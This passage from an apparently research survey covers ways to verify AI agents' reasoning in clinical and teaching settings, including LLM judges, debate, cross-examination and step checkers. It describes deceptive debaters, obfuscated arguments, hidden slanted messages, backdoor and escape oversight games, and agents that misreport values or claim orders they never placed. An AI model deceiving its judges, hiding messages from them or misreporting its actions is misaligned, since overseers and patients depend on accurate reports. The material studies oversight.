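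Training with the verifier produced modest gains. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, a small model answered 57.7 percent correctly after training on final answers alone and 60.2 percent after training with the verifier. Using a judge model instead of fixed rules gave 58.3 percent. In a separate test, rewarding only the use of the right evidence raised accuracy only slightly, from 46.8 to 47.3 percent. The judge model did slightly better than the rules on mathematics problems with images, possibly because the rules checked which part of an image the agent had used but not whether the agent had understood it.

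A medical version could catch the invented AFP result by checking whether the record system had returned that value. It would still pass the weak inference that a normal AFP counts against a seminoma, as long as the value was real. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that passing a check establishes only the property tested, and that their agents worked on fairly short tasks.

### Agents that work in patient records

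*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 tasks based on real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. The agents worked in a test copy of an electronic health record, where they could search the patient's data, order tests and drugs, and write notes. Each task took an average of 27 tool calls. The researchers divided the tasks into 670 checkpoints, which here were milestones graded after the run.

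The best agent, GPT-5.5, completed 46 percent of the tasks, but only 28 percent in all three attempts. These results date from May 2026, and newer models would probably score higher. Each task has about seven checkpoints, so if failures were independent, a 46 percent success rate would mean passing 89 percent of checkpoints.

When GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 failed to carry out an action, it had usually written the order in its note but never placed it. A doctor who read the note would assume that the patient was getting the drug. A program can catch this by searching the record for the order, which is how the benchmark graded many of the actions. Mistakes in clinical reasoning were more common and harder to catch this way. Most were omissions, such as a missing dose, monitoring plan or safety warning. In *CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of long healthcare workflows, a run passes only if the saved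 record satisfies fixed rules and a judge model also approves it.

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested how well LLM judges catch known errors. She planted one error in each copy of correct runs in a simulated health record, which gave 416 faulty runs. Six open models then judged the faulty and correct versions separately. Her main measure is the share of faulty runs a judge flags minus the share of the matching correct runs it flags, so a judge that flags everything scores 0.

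Judges that saw only the task and the final answer scored about 0 and flagged more than half of the correct runs. With the full trajectory, they scored 0.75 and flagged 6 percent of the correct runs. Most of the improvement came from seeing the agent's tool calls and what the record returned. Adding the agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it made the judges worse at noticing when the agent had misreported a value, perhaps because the explanation made the wrong value seem plausible.

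The table shows the percentage of each type of error that each method caught. The benchmark's own grader relies on prepared answers and rules for each task, which a hospital wouldn't have for a new patient.

| Planted error | Benchmark's grader | Rule-based checker | Judge models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 100 | 100 | 93 |
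| Wrong unit | 100 | 30 | 99 |
| Decision contradicts the test result | 100 | 100 | 78 |
| Laboratory check skipped before an order | 0 | 100 | 95 |
| Misreported value | 100 | 70 | 49 |
| Order reported but never placed | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 100 | 0 | 95 |

The benchmark's grader missed every skipped laboratory check because it examined only the order itself, not what came before it. The rule-based checker and the judges missed different errors, and together they caught 97 percent of all the errors when a majority of judges had to agree. That is a strong result for a method that doesn't need the answers in advance. However, Ghafouri used the same rule-based checker to select the correct runs, so the study can't show how often the checker would raise false alarms.

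In 9 of 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge passed the error even though its explanation included the contradiction between the reported value and the record. Medical training didn't reliably improve error detection. MedGemma, a medical model, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the general model of the same size and family caught all nine. The tasks were short, each run had only one planted error, and the study didn't include the leading closed models.

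Even a good judge would raise many false alarms if errors were rare. Ghafouri calculates that if 1 percent of runs were faulty, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be real. At 5 percent, the share would be 63 percent.

The rule-based checker also found nine lucky successes among the 587 runs without planted errors that the benchmark's grader had passed. In these nine, the agent correctly placed no order but never looked up the test result that would justify that decision. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) warns that training on the final action alone can reward such behaviour.

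A record system could also enforce the order of steps. The simulated system in *Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026) gives the agent a running summary of which calls are completed, invalid, or still waiting on a prerequisite. A hospital system could use the same idea to hold the amoxicillin order until an allergy search had succeeded. This rule would work even if both the agent and its checker overlooked the failed search.

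### Agents that do teachers' work

Teachers at schools and universities post materials, grades and messages in a learning-management system, the equivalent of a health record. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a simulated learning-management system for *Are Agents Ready to Teach?*, with 137 tasks that include grading, revising lessons and contacting students. They check whether the agent changed the right file, whether it gathered the evidence before acting, and whether its materials and messages fit that evidence.

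In one task, an economics instructor wants to help students with the topics they did worst on in the autumn 2023 midterm. The agent has to find the exam results, calculate which topics were weakest, revise the existing Week 5 slides, write a short quiz and then tell the class. Only 13 of 120 attempts on elasticity were correct, for example. A more recent quiz is easier to find but covers different topics. GPT-5.5 completed the task. GLM-5.1 wrote plausible new material but left the Week 5 slides unchanged, so a checker that read only the new material could have approved the work.

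The slides and quiz are easy to correct until students use them, but no one can take back a message the class has read. The benchmark therefore requires the agent to finish the materials before it announces them. A school would also want to check, before the message is sent, that it doesn't reveal any student's results.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 0.704 out of 1 on these tasks. The 17 models averaged 0.893 on separate questions that gave them the evidence and asked for a teaching decision, so deciding what to do seems easier for them than carrying it out. They did worst on the six longest workflows, averaging 0.321, compared with 0.559 on the other tasks in the system.

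Degree plans are easier to check because most of the rules are explicit. In *KnowPlan*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first had a language model plan students' courses directly. It met 88.6 percent of prerequisites but broke at least one firm rule, such as a workload limit, in 26.5 percent of requests. In their own system, the language model only interprets the student's request, and an exact solver builds the plan. When the solver had an accurate set of rules, every plan was valid.

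The rules can be incomplete because another part of the system extracts them from university websites. If it misses a prerequisite, the solver may produce an invalid plan, and a checker that uses the same rules will approve it. Cao and colleagues avoided this in their tests by checking the plans against a separate set of rules that people had reviewed, and found that the full system produced valid plans for 99.5 percent of 1,000 requests. A university that relied only on the extracted rules would lack this check, and a student might not learn about a missing prerequisite until her final year.

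## Using AI arguments and divided expertise to help a human judge

Software can hold a drug order until an allergy search succeeds, but it can't decide whether a normal blood result counts against a tumour. A person has to judge steps like that, and she rarely has the 50 minutes it might take to check a 100-step trace. Several methods have AI models argue about the trace first, so she needs to judge only the disputed steps. Another method has each specialist judge only the part she knows.

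### From a hundred steps to one

The simplest method is critique, in which a model lists possible errors in the trace and a person checks the list. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which people who saw AI critiques of summaries found about 50 percent more flaws than they did unaided. But models also invent flaws, which waste the reviewer's time, and checking the list doesn't reveal errors that the model missed.

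In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge who may know less than either of them picks the winner. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is right, a model's best strategy for winning is to tell the truth.

Cross-examination narrows the dispute further, to a single step. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a version in which one model goes through a computation step by step, and a second model either accepts each step or stops the debate to challenge it. The judge checks only the challenged step, and whichever model is right about that step wins. If checking a step takes 30 seconds, the judge would spend only 30 seconds on a 100-step trace, provided that the challenger stops at a real error whenever there is one.

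A person can also question a single model that argues for one answer. Researchers call this consultancy, and they often compare debate with it.

### A debate about one blood test

In the case of the young man with a firm nodule in one testicle, the agent wrote that a normal AFP level made a seminoma or a related tumour less likely. Suppose a second model challenges that step and a family doctor is the judge.

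The defender argues that AFP is a standard marker for the group of tumours that includes seminoma, so a normal level counts against the whole group. The challenger replies that AFP is a marker for some tumours in the group, such as yolk sac tumours, but that pure seminomas don't produce it. If the defender doesn't concede, the models disagree about one fact, which the doctor can look up in a minute or two. She doesn't have to read the other steps or work out the diagnosis herself.

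Debate could help even more with an invented AFP result. The challenger can ask where the value is, and the defender has to point to a page, so the reviewer doesn't have to search the whole record.

The honest side can win only if the challenger knows that pure seminomas don't produce AFP. Two copies of the same model may both lack this knowledge, and then neither raises the point. The doctor also has to be able to check the disputed claim. If it depended on the reading of a tissue image, she might have to go by which model sounded more convincing. And she has to look the fact up rather than assume the challenger is right.

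A dishonest debater can build a long argument containing an error that neither side can trace to a specific step. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Holland and colleagues mention a newer form of debate that lets an honest model win with about as much computing as its opponent, but only under certain assumptions about how stable the argument is.

The honest side must also be able to explain its answer. Recchia and colleagues point out that a model may recognise a pattern correctly without being able to explain how, and that training it to win debates could then teach it to prefer answers that are easier to defend. This could matter in radiology, where an AI might read a scan correctly but be unable to justify its reading in words.

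### How much debate helps people and AI judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues reported five experiments with 507 people. The topics were ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each judge chose between a true and a false statement. In the main experiment, the judge then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and chose again. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

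Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent among judges who instead questioned a single model, which argued for either the true or the false statement.

The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks. Judges who ignored the debate and guessed between the two statements would have averaged 50 percent, which is also an improvement on 41.3 percent. The percentages imply that only about 90 people judged these debates, and the 9-point gap between the two groups' final scores could easily be due to chance.

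Combining the verdicts of several judges gave better results. When Carro and colleagues weighted judges' votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Letting judges discuss the debate afterwards did not improve the results. A clinic with three reviewers might therefore do better to collect their verdicts separately. However, the judges in this study were members of the public, and doctors judging medical questions could behave differently.

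The results for AI judges were mixed:

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Of the models in the table, only GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B had statistically significant changes. The models also had less room to improve than the people. In another test, the researchers instructed each model to hold a true or false belief about the topic, so that it started near 50 percent. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3 to 60.1 percent but left Claude Sonnet 4 roughly unchanged.

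The paper's title therefore overstates the contrast between people and AI. But debate did not significantly help any of the three small open models, so a hospital shouldn't assume that a cheap model could replace its doctors as the judge.

### One critique may be enough

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a simpler kind of debate on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution and defended it, a critic could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. For comparison, the judge also assessed solutions using only the proposer's defence.

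The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points with three of the five pairs of models, and made no difference with the other two. The score is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for wrong ones. With the three pairs that improved, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before.

The successful pairs differed from the other two in having a critic that was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and a judge that checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the judge checked much less after a critic objected and treated the objection as evidence in itself. A busy doctor prone to automation bias might do the same. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

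Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, and a single critique gave most of the benefit while using fewer resources. This suits clinics and schools, where staff have little time to read long debates. Before relying on a critic, a hospital could plant errors in some reasoning traces and test whether the critic finds more of them than its doctors do. It could also record whether the doctors open the patient's file when the critic objects. However, the researchers leave open whether the method works where a program can't verify the answers, as it can for programming problems and logic puzzles.

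### When the models try to agree

In an ordinary debate, each model has to keep defending its answer even after a good objection. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets models switch answers. Two models with different answers look for the crux, the premise or inference their disagreement depends on. In the debate about the nodule, the crux is whether pure seminomas produce AFP. After each exchange, a model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. The discussion ends when they agree or after five rounds, and a weaker model then reads it and gives a final answer.

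The researchers used 620 difficult exam questions that one model answered correctly and the other answered incorrectly. Judges averaged 62.1 percent accuracy after these discussions and 49.2 percent after debates, a difference of 12.9 percentage points. The difference was 21.3 points with one pair of models and 4.3 with the other.

The judges mostly accepted whatever answer the models agreed on, though. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the two models reached agreement in 607 of 619 discussions, and the judge adopted their answer in 605 of those. The 62.1 percent score therefore mostly measures how often the models settled on the right answer. A judge who followed the stronger model in each pair, without any discussion, would have scored 64.6 percent, but might not have known which model was stronger.

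Jiang and colleagues call it an agreement trap when both models settle on the wrong answer. A doctor would then see two confident, matching answers and no dispute to look into, which could be worse than open disagreement. They also found that more capable judges did slightly better with debate, so a specialist may learn more from an argument than from a consensus, while a less expert reviewer may find the consensus easier to use.

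### When the judge falls further behind

Oversight becomes less reliable as the AI's lead over its judge grows. The mathematical model in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* gives the overseer a rating G and the system a rating H for the task at hand. The overseer succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

With equal ratings, this is 50 percent. An overseer who is 400 points behind succeeds about 9 percent of the time.

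These ratings measure skill at one task, which may rise faster or slower than general ability. The researchers therefore had models play four oversight games against each other and estimated how often the overseer would succeed if the system were 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
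| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping | 9.4% |

At this gap, debate does less than 2 percentage points better than a judge picking sides at random, who would be right 50 percent of the time, even though it looks much safer than the other methods. The estimates are also optimistic, because they allow a chain of models in which each oversees a slightly stronger one, and they assume the best number of links.

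More capable judges did better on the main set of debate questions, and more capable debaters were no better at misleading the judges. Improving the judge may therefore be worthwhile even when the debaters are very strong. The evidence is limited because the games are simple and the models were deceptive only when prompted to be.

### True evidence that misleads

Holland and colleagues objected in September 2026 that a debate can reach the right verdict and still leave the judge with a false impression. In their example, a debater shows that a bridge is unsafe by selecting accurate evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict about the bridge but may also come to believe something about its owners that nobody tested. A medical debater could likewise prove that a patient needs treatment for high blood pressure while citing only trials of one drug.

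In their mathematical version, the debater reports a probability at each step and shifts every report slightly in the same direction. Each shift is too small for the opponent to challenge, but the hidden message becomes clearer as the rounds go on.

Holland and colleagues partly remedy this by letting the cross-examiner challenge a persistent lean as well as a single error. The average lean needed for a successful challenge shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds. If a single report had to be off by 0.10 to be challenged successfully, an average lean of 0.02 over 25 rounds would be enough. This leaves less room for bias, but the judge has to check more, and their guarantee covers only the kind of disclosure they studied.

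The remedy is hard to apply to a clinical argument because nobody can average the slant of 25 sentences. But a cross-examiner could ask which relevant trials the other side left out.

### Questions with a known chance of catching an error

A stricter approach counts a check only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it, however persuasive the model is. This approach comes from interactive proofs, an area of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, September 2026) adapts it to a person questioning a language model. The claim stays fixed throughout. The person rejects it if any check fails and accepts it only after enough checks have passed.

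If a false claim passes each independent check with probability 0.5, it passes five with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. Checks this strong exist for some calculations. Suppose a model claims to have multiplied two large matrices (grids of numbers). Redoing the multiplication by hand would take a long time, but a person can multiply a random column of zeros and ones by the two original matrices in turn, then multiply the same column by the claimed product, and compare the answers. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time.

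People also make mistakes when they check. Let q be the probability that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out properly, and c the probability that she carries it out properly. In the worst case, a false claim passes every check she gets wrong, so its chance of passing one check is

1 − c(1 − q).

With q = 0.5 and c = 0.9, this is 0.55, and the chance of passing five checks rises from 3 to 5 percent. Mistakes can do more harm to true claims, because a single one may be enough for a rejection:

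| Checks the person carries out properly | False claims that pass five checks, at most | True claims that pass five checks, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.1% | 100% |
| 99% | 3.3% | 95% |
| 90% | 5.0% | 59% |

The last column assumes the model always answers the person's questions adequately. If it sometimes doesn't, true claims fail even more often. Adding checks makes false claims less likely to pass but also gives true claims more chances to fail.

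Dependent checks also weaken the bound, because the 0.5 has to hold at every check regardless of earlier results. Suppose a trace contains an invented AFP result, and a reviewer checks five later steps against it instead of the patient's record. All five may agree with it. If a false claim that passes the first check is certain to pass the other four, its chance of passing all five is still 50 percent.

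Most clinical traces don't allow such strong checks. If one step in 100 is wrong, checking a random step finds it only 1 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example of a conference timetable with 100 requirements. A person who gets one check in ten wrong would need more than 300 random checks to bring the chance of accepting a faulty timetable below 5 percent. Checking the whole list twice would take 200 checks and miss a fault only 1 percent of the time, if the mistakes were independent.

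She could choose questions based on her suspicions, but the model's answers might then steer her away from the error. Zhang and colleagues suggest mixing these questions with random checks, so that the model can't predict everything she will look at.

Checks of individual steps can also go wrong if the reviewer lacks context. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judgements of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

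Nobody has measured how reliably people would carry out the checks in this method. The researchers ran simulations in which one model questioned another, but they did not include the formal checks. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15 percent of another model's wrong answers and 67 percent of its right ones. On a harder exam, it accepted 32 percent of the wrong answers and 25 percent of the right ones, so its approval did not indicate that an answer was correct.

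### What a specialist can rule out

Sometimes no available specialist can name the right diagnosis, but several can each rule some out. A cardiologist, for example, may be sure only that the patient doesn't have heart disease. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use such exclusions, known as complementary labels, to estimate how often an AI is right.

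Suppose each case has K possible answers, one of them correct, and the AI is right with probability A. For each case, a specialist excludes one wrong answer, and each of the K − 1 wrong answers is equally likely to be the one she excludes. When the AI is right, it can't have picked the excluded answer. When it is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − A, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong answers, and the chance that this is the excluded one is 1/(K − 1). The rate r at which the AI picks the excluded answer is therefore

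r = (1 − A)/(K − 1),

which rearranges to

A = 1 − (K − 1)r.

With four options and a rate of 10 percent, accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70 percent, and nobody has to know the right answer to any of these cases to calculate it.

An exclusion carries less information than a full answer, so the accuracy estimate is less precise. With 100 cases and a true accuracy of 70 percent, the standard error is 9 percentage points, compared with 4.6 when the right answers are known. It would take about 386 exclusions to match the precision of 100 full answers.

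Yin and colleagues pick a specialist at random for each case, regardless of the symptoms, so that each specialist is equally likely to be chosen. They then ask her whether the answer falls in her field. If she says yes, the right answer is known; otherwise, one possible answer is ruled out.

Ordinary hospital records would violate this assumption, because hospitals choose specialists according to the symptoms. If a cardiologist rules out heart disease in a man with chest pain, she has probably excluded the wrong answer that an AI would be most likely to give. Suppose the AI is right 70 percent of the time, and half of its errors fall on the excluded answer instead of a third. It then picks the excluded answer 15 percent of the time, and the formula gives an accuracy of only 55 percent. If specialists mostly excluded unlikely diagnoses, the estimate would be too high. An AI that picked those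 diagnoses only 3 percent of the time would appear to be 91 percent accurate.

A hospital could avoid this by assigning specialists at random for a test set, though some would then have to judge cases outside their field, such as dermatologists assessing chest pain. Random assignment doesn't protect against specialists' errors. If 2 percent of the exclusions removed the true diagnosis, the estimate in the first example would fall from 70 to 66 percent. The formula also assumes that exactly one option is right, which is false for a patient with both heart failure and pneumonia.

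Even an accurate estimate describes only the AI's final answers across many cases, so it can help a hospital choose a system but can't help a doctor check a particular reasoning trace.

### Rejecting an answer for the wrong reason

The debate experiments above mostly measured whether the judge reached the right verdict, not whether she found the real error. A critic might persuade a doctor to reject the trace about the testicular nodule because it doesn't mention the patient's family history. Her verdict would be right, but she could then add the history and leave the faulty AFP inference in place.

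The later version of *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tests the two abilities separately. It uses solutions to problems in medicine and several other subjects, and experts have noted what is wrong with each flawed solution. The judge marks a solution as correct or flawed and describes any error she finds. A language model then compares her description with the expert's note.

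One of the medical sets has 222 AI-written solutions to MedQA's licensing exam questions. The researchers chose questions that models tend to get wrong, and the 160 flawed solutions contain the models' own mistakes rather than planted ones. Another set covers surgery and requires a judgement on each sentence.

| Task | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing questions: correct or flawed (F1) | 0.94 | 0.55 |
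| Licensing questions: real error identified | 80% | 34% |
| Surgery: correct or flawed (F1) | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Surgery: real error identified | 82% | 85% |

On the licensing questions, a single clinician identified the real error in only about a third of the flawed solutions. Her F1 score of 0.55 was also poor, since marking every solution as correct would have scored 0.44. Recchia and colleagues caution that several clinicians together might have done better. For surgery, the human figures come from a majority vote of three clinicians, who did about as well as the best model, but their figure for identifying errors rests on only 39 flawed sentences.

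A model can also be good at rejecting flawed solutions but much worse at identifying what is wrong with them. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but GPT-4o identified fewer real errors. If a hospital chose a critic only by how well it judged whether solutions were correct, that critic could point doctors to the wrong step.

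Judges had the most trouble with flawed reasoning that reached a correct conclusion. In one programming test, each argument correctly stated whether a program worked but gave faulty reasons. The best model identified the real fault in 40 percent of these arguments, while human experts identified it in 26 percent. The experts often disagreed, so some of the faults may have been open to interpretation.

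## Choosing which steps a person reviews

Critics and checkers can narrow a trace to a few doubtful steps, but a hospital or school still has to decide which steps a person will review. The table lists six rules for choosing them.

| Rule | What it uses | What triggers a review | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Nothing about the case | A random draw | Any error in a trace that nobody draws |
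| Fixed checkpoints | Position in the chain | The work reaches a set point, such as every 25th step | Errors that do harm before the next checkpoint or leave no sign there |
| Low confidence | The model's confidence in its answer | Confidence below a threshold | Confident errors |
| Disagreement | Verdicts from several models or runs | The verdicts differ | Errors that every model or run misses |
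| High harm | The type of action, sometimes with patient data | The action could do serious harm | Errors in harmless-looking steps that a dangerous action relies on |
| Subgoals | The stages of the agent's plan | The agent proposes or finishes a stage | Wrong actions inside a stage that looks complete |

### Random samples, dangerous actions and subgoals

Reviewing a random sample of traces catches few of the errors, but it lets a doctor estimate how common errors are, including those that no other selection rule would pick up. If 50 of 1,000 traces contain an error and she reads 65 at random, she will see about three of the 50. If she reads 300 random traces and finds no errors, she can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of traces contain one, assuming she would have noticed any errors.

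When steps are chosen by potential harm, the reviewer checks those where a mistake would do the most damage. For the woman with the penicillin allergy, this rule would stop the agent before it ordered amoxicillin. It wouldn't trigger a review of the allergy search that timed out, because a search can't itself hurt anyone. The reviewer therefore has to look back at the steps that led to the order.

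An action's danger can also depend on the patient. Ghafouri used fixed rules to grade the potential harm of the errors she planted, and failing to replace a patient's magnesium got the highest grade if the level was below 1.0 mg/dL. A hospital using such a rule would have to take the level from the patient's record rather than the agent's report, because the rule could underrate the danger if the agent had misread the value.

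With subgoals, a person reviews the stages of a plan instead of every action. A 100-step run might have eight stages, such as "check allergies" and "choose an antibiotic". Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that splitting a task into high-level goals and low-level actions makes human oversight easier. But a reviewer who sees only a sensible plan can miss a failed action. "Check allergies" was the right subgoal for the woman with the chest infection, and the agent would have reported it as done. A reviewer needs to see evidence for each stage, such as the allergy list the search returned.

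### Sorting 1,000 traces

A step checker can do the first sorting, so that a person reads only the traces it flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 traces contain an error. The PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on medical reasoning flagged the first error in 92.3 percent of faulty traces and raised a false alarm on 2.0 percent of clean ones. At those rates:

- 0.923 × 50, or about 46, of the faulty traces go to a person.
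- 0.020 × 950, or 19, of the clean traces go with them.
- About 4 faulty traces get through.

The reviewer reads 65 of the 1,000 traces, and 71 percent of those 65 contain an error, compared with 5 percent of all 1,000. The faulty traces in this benchmark average about ten steps. At 30 seconds a step, reading 65 traces of that length would take about five hours, and reading all 1,000 would take about 80.

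Other published rates give very different results. *VeryTrace* (2026) describes a checker for school mathematics that accepted 9.7 percent of faulty solutions and rejected 11.4 percent of correct ones. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of whether a trace also predicts the right answer to a slightly altered question. The table applies these rates, and those of two of Ghafouri's judges, to the same 1,000 traces.

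| Checker | Error recall | False alarms | Traces to review | Faulty traces missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng's PRM | 92.3% | 2.0% | 65 | 4 |
| MedGemma 27B | 78% | 3% | 68 | 11 |
| VeryTrace | 90.3% | 11.4% | 153 | 5 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 96% | 14% | 181 | 2 |
| Altered-question test | 83.6% | 45.5% | 474 | 8 |

These results come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but they show how much the false-alarm rate matters when most traces are clean. The altered-question test catches more errors than MedGemma but flags nearly half of all traces for a person to review.

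A reviewer can also miss errors in the traces she receives. If she caught only a third of the errors, as the physicians who edited messages to patients did, she would correct about 15 of the 46 faulty traces she received from Zheng's PRM, and 35 of the original 50 would remain uncorrected. The checker's flags might help her catch more errors by showing her where to look.

### Why the rates may not hold in practice

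Zheng and colleagues planted the errors in their benchmark. Faulty traces contained 3.3 wrong steps on average, so the PRM had several chances to flag each trace. A real trace may have only one wrong step, and that step may be hard to detect. The PRM flagged 53.4 percent of missing prerequisites. If each of the 50 faulty traces had one missing prerequisite and no other error, the PRM would miss about 23 traces instead of 4.

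Models may also handle planted errors better than natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained models to correct planted errors. Two of them, Gemma and Llama, did more than 40 percentage points better on those errors than on their own mistakes. This experiment tested self-correction, so the gap could be smaller for a separate checker.

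When errors are rarer, each flag is also less likely to be correct, as with Ghafouri's judges. If only 10 of the 1,000 traces were faulty, fewer than a third of the traces that Zheng's PRM sent to a person would contain an error.

A hospital can measure its own miss rate by having experts read a random sample of the traces that the checker passed. The sample must be large when few of those traces are faulty. In the first example, the checker passed 935 traces, of which about 4 were faulty, so a sample of 100 would have only about a one-in-three chance of including a faulty one.

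### How far a final result can reveal an early mistake

Using fixed checkpoints requires deciding how far apart to put them. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) works out an answer for the related problem of learning from final results which step of a long process tends to go wrong. One example is a factory that makes silicon wafers in 50 stages and tests them only at the end. If an early stage sometimes introduces a defect, the final tests contain some evidence of it, but every later stage makes the wafers that left the early stage with the defect harder to tell from those that didn't.

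Emadi calls the greatest distance at which the evidence is still usable the critical horizon. Measured in steps, it is roughly

ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **n** is the number of finished cases with known outcomes, assuming the cases are independent.
- **Δ²** measures how much the state of the work differs just after the step, depending on whether the step was right or wrong. Statisticians call this measure the chi-squared divergence, and it is 0 if there is no difference.
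- **η** (eta) is the largest share of that difference that can survive each later step. It lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means that the evidence fades faster.

After d further steps, at most ηᵈΔ² of the difference remains, so telling a good step from a bad one takes at least about 1/(ηᵈΔ²) outcomes. Setting this equal to n and solving for d gives the formula.

In Emadi's example, the factory has tested 10,000 wafers and Δ² is 0.2, so nΔ² is 2,000 and its natural logarithm is 7.60. If η is 0.85, ln(1/η) is 0.1625 and the horizon is 7.60/0.1625, or about 47 steps. The first few of the 50 stages are then too far from the final test, so the factory needs at least one earlier checkpoint. If η is 0.90, ln(1/η) is 0.1054 and the horizon is about 72 steps, so final tests alone can be enough.

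More data extends the horizon only slowly. With η at 0.90, doubling the number of wafers adds fewer than seven steps. Repeated attempts by a model to finish the same problem also help less than they seem to, because attempts from the same starting point tend to succeed or fail together. In Emadi's test on grade-school word problems, even a large number of such attempts gave only about as much information as two independent ones.

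### Why even spacing is best for learning

A step's effects need to remain visible only until the next checkpoint, so the hardest step to learn about is the one at the start of the longest gap between checkpoints.

In a 100-step trace with three checkpoints, placing them after steps 25, 50 and 75 makes every gap 25 steps long. Any other arrangement leaves at least one longer gap, since the four gaps must add up to 100. With checkpoints after steps 10, 20 and 30, the last gap is 70 steps. If η is 0.90, learning about the hardest step would take (1/0.90)⁴⁵, or about 115, times as many outcomes as it would with even spacing. Emadi proves that even spacing gives the best worst case whenever the evidence fades at the same rate throughout. When the rate varies, the best method is to place each checkpoint as late as the available data allow, which puts more checkpoints where the evidence fades fastest.

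This theorem is about learning from many outcomes, so it does not show that evenly spaced checks catch every error in a single case. If an agent orders amoxicillin at step 40 for a patient who is allergic to it, a review after step 50 may come too late, and a reviewer who looks in time can still overlook the allergy. A checkpoint just before the order would protect the patient better than an evenly spaced one. Using the formula also requires estimating Δ² and η for clinical or classroom reasoning.

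*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) places its checkpoints at clinical decisions instead. Its auditors judge each decision on the evidence available at the time and rate its validity separately from its potential harm. They then return to the first failure that someone could have acted on and test whether corrective feedback leads to sound decisions without creating a new danger.

### Sending uncertain grades to a teacher

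Confidence rules are common in research on automatic grading. Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) tested one in *CHiLLER* on short written answers from a master's course in data mining. Their model gives each possible grade a score s, then converts it into a probability by dividing exp(s/T) by the sum of exp(s/T) over all possible grades, where T is the temperature. The highest probability is the model's confidence, and an answer goes to the teacher when that confidence is below 0.50.

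The number T, called the temperature, corrects overconfidence. If three possible grades have scores of 0, 1 and 2, the model's confidence in the third is 67 percent when T is 1 but only 45 percent when T is 3. The third grade is still the most likely in both cases. The researchers chose T so that the model's confidence matched how often it was right on answers a teacher had already graded.

The researchers tested the system on 180 answers. In 12 of them, the model's grade was at least two marks away from the teacher's, which they count as a large error.

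| Confidence threshold | Answers sent to the teacher | Large errors sent | Large errors accepted | Accepted grades that match the teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 19 | 8 | 4 | 78.9% |
| 0.50 | 29 | 9 | 3 | 82.1% |
| 0.60 | 53 | 11 | 1 | 86.6% |

At the 0.50 threshold, the teacher reviews 16 percent of the answers and sees three quarters of the large errors. But about 27 of the 151 accepted grades differ from hers, mostly by one mark, which could matter to a student near the pass mark.

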